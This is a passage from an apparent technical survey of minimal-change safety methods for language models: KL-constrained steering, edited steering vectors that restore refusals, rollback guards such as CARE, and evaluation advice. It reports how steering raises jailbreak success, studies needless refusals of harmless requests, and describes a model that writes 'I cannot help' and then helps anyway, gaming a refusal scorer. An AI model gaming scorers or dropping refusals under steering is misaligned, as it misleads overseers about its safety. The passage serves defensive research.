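| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer and safety fine-tuning | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

At a strength of 0.75, both steered models resist the attacks equally well, and KL-then-steer recovers about a quarter of the lost helpfulness. According to the abstract, the best version, which includes safety fine-tuning, prevents 44 per cent of jailbreaks, but in the main results jailbreaks fall by only about a third, from 20.3 to 13.5 per cent. Fine-tuning alone achieved most of that reduction. Steering the original model only when Llama Guard 2 flagged a request worked about as well as KL-then-steer without a detector.

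In a similar approach, *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces one component of one layer with a trained substitute and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training pushes the substitute towards a target behaviour while penalising KL divergence from the unsteered model on harmful requests, so that the model keeps refusing them. Ordinary steering vectors can then act on the substitute.

The target in their experiments was a preference for accepting correction. On Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary steering vector raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11.4 to 42.5 per cent. With the substitute, the rate was 14.4 per cent. However, both methods raised the preference for correction only from 77.1 per cent to just under 80 per cent, so there was little benefit to preserve. The results for Gemma-3-12B are more convincing. Steering the original model raised the preference from 73.2 to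 82.0 per cent, and harmful requests succeeded 35.0 per cent of the time. With the substitute, the preference rose to 84.1 per cent and harmful requests succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, edit the steering vector, not the model. They look for a direction whose removal from the vector restores refusals of harmful requests. The removal must leave the vector's intended effect nearly the same and must not increase refusals of harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time without steering, 26.8 per cent with the original vector and 7.5 per cent with the edited one.

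These methods protect only the behaviors their training data cover. For example, a vector edited to preserve refusals may still make the model more sycophantic unless the constraints also cover sycophancy.

### Going back before correcting

A detector that reads text as the model writes it may fire too late for a small correction. In the 17-string example, once the model has written 0 as the first digit, it can reach the other 16 strings only by going back to the start.

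CARE allows for this by hiding the latest 40 tokens from the user. If a guard model classifies the text as unsafe, the program deletes the hidden tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and writes a replacement. In one version, the model starts the replacement by criticising its own mistake, so the user can see that something changed. Users of this version waited an average of 57 tokens, including the initial delay of 40. The other 17 correspond to about 0.4 rewrites per response.

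A fixed rollback of 40 tokens is too short if the answer took a harmful turn 100 tokens earlier. *RBCBF*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats a violation as the result of risk that builds up over the text, and uses that risk to choose where to roll back to. The method returns to a decisive earlier step, then corrects the next-token probabilities under several rules at once. According to the abstract, it produces fewer harmful responses than earlier rollback methods and repeats violations less often. This is evidence of better targeting, but the abstract gives no figures and calls the correction "invasive", so it doesn't show that the method makes the least change.

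In *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, Tan, Dong and colleagues also add up risk over the whole text. They argue that earlier defences reject too much harmless content.

Another approach trains the model to signal when it needs to go back and how far. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), attacks on such a model succeeded 1 per cent of the time. Blocking the signal raised the rate to 18 per cent, while blocking it only in the middle of responses raised it to 7 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from corrections made after the answer is under way.

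With a longer rollback, the program must either hold back more text or retract words that the user has already read. Actions are harder still to undo, since deleting tokens does not reverse a payment. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train guardrails to predict trouble and replace risky actions with safe ones. They tested these guardrails in simulated driving and online shopping.

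### Checking the result

Testing a method at several strengths, including zero, on prompts set aside for tuning avoids the mistake of judging it by one badly chosen setting. Sprejer and colleagues, for example, tested Auto Steer at only one strength. In BarrierSteer's results, doubling the strength was enough to turn a useful filter into a damaging one.

The best setting for least-change steering is usually the weakest one that reliably meets the goal. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) applies this rule to each flagged input by trying up to five strengths and using the smallest that changes the response enough. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) instead learns the strength together with the vector and steers only a few prompt tokens. Learning the strength removes the need to tune it afterwards, but testing weaker settings would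 still show whether it is stronger than necessary.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, choose the strength that gives the most control rather than the least change, but their other precautions are useful here too. They prefer a strength in a stable range to an isolated peak when several score about equally well, and then keep it fixed for all later tests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, one steering method raised a score for avoiding hallucination from 0.59 to 0.78, but adding a role instruction reduced it to 0.67. Retuning the strength for that test could have hidden the weakness.

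**Methods should be compared at equal effect**, by plotting their side effects against their effect on the target. Otherwise, a method may seem to have few side effects only because it does very little. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a model asked to rewrite texts copied the original in 13.2 per cent of cases, which guarantees no side effects. In the PatchBench results above, three methods each refuse about 88 per cent of harmful requests but answer 48, 65 and 74 per cent of the harmless neighbours.

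Setting a minimum quality is a weaker substitute. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports each method's largest effect among settings that score above 85 out of 100 for both fluency and following the prompt. Raising the threshold barely affects weak methods, whose text already passes, so the ranking of methods can depend on the threshold chosen.

**A scorer that the method did not optimise against** catches improvements that exist only in the training score. Li and Kasneci optimise the probability of words that usually begin a refusal, such as "cannot", but use another model to judge whether the full response is harmful. A model that wrote "I cannot help with that" and then helped anyway could do well on the first measure but would fail the second.

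The new scorer also needs checking against human judgements. Canesse and colleagues had three people label 202 responses, and their automatic classifier agreed with the majority 92.6 per cent of the time. It missed 11 refusals and wrongly labelled 4 other responses as refusals, so it slightly overstates how often the steered models answer harmless requests.

**Drawing many samples for each prompt** reveals whether the answers have become less varied. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports such a loss in image generation. After training with a KL penalty, a model kept 52 per cent of its original variety among images for the same prompt, compared with 46 per cent without the penalty, so the penalty prevented little of the loss.

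**Tests should cover abstention and factual claims.** They should include questions the model should decline to answer, to catch lost expressions of doubt; harmless questions, to catch needless refusals; and source texts that contain bad news, to catch reversed findings. They should also be in the languages that users write in. On the smaller Gemma model, Yang and colleagues found that the target effect mostly carried over from English to four other languages, but 11 of 13 methods made answers less relevant in those languages than they did in English.

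**Logging how often and how much the filter acts can reveal that a supposedly selective filter acts almost constantly.** It can also reveal changes after release. A useful log records, for each response, whether the filter fired, the size of the push or the probability it removed, how many tokens it deleted and how many times it retried.

Counting interventions is a poor way to detect a rise in bad responses, however. If the number of bad responses in the earlier example doubled from 100 to 200, the detector would fire 2,186 times instead of 2,093, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone also has to read a sample of the flagged responses, where the share of bad ones would rise from 4.5 to 8.7 per cent. Reading a sample of the unflagged responses would reveal almost nothing, because only about one in 20,000 is bad. To estimate how many bad responses the detector misses, developers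 have to run it on responses they already know are bad.
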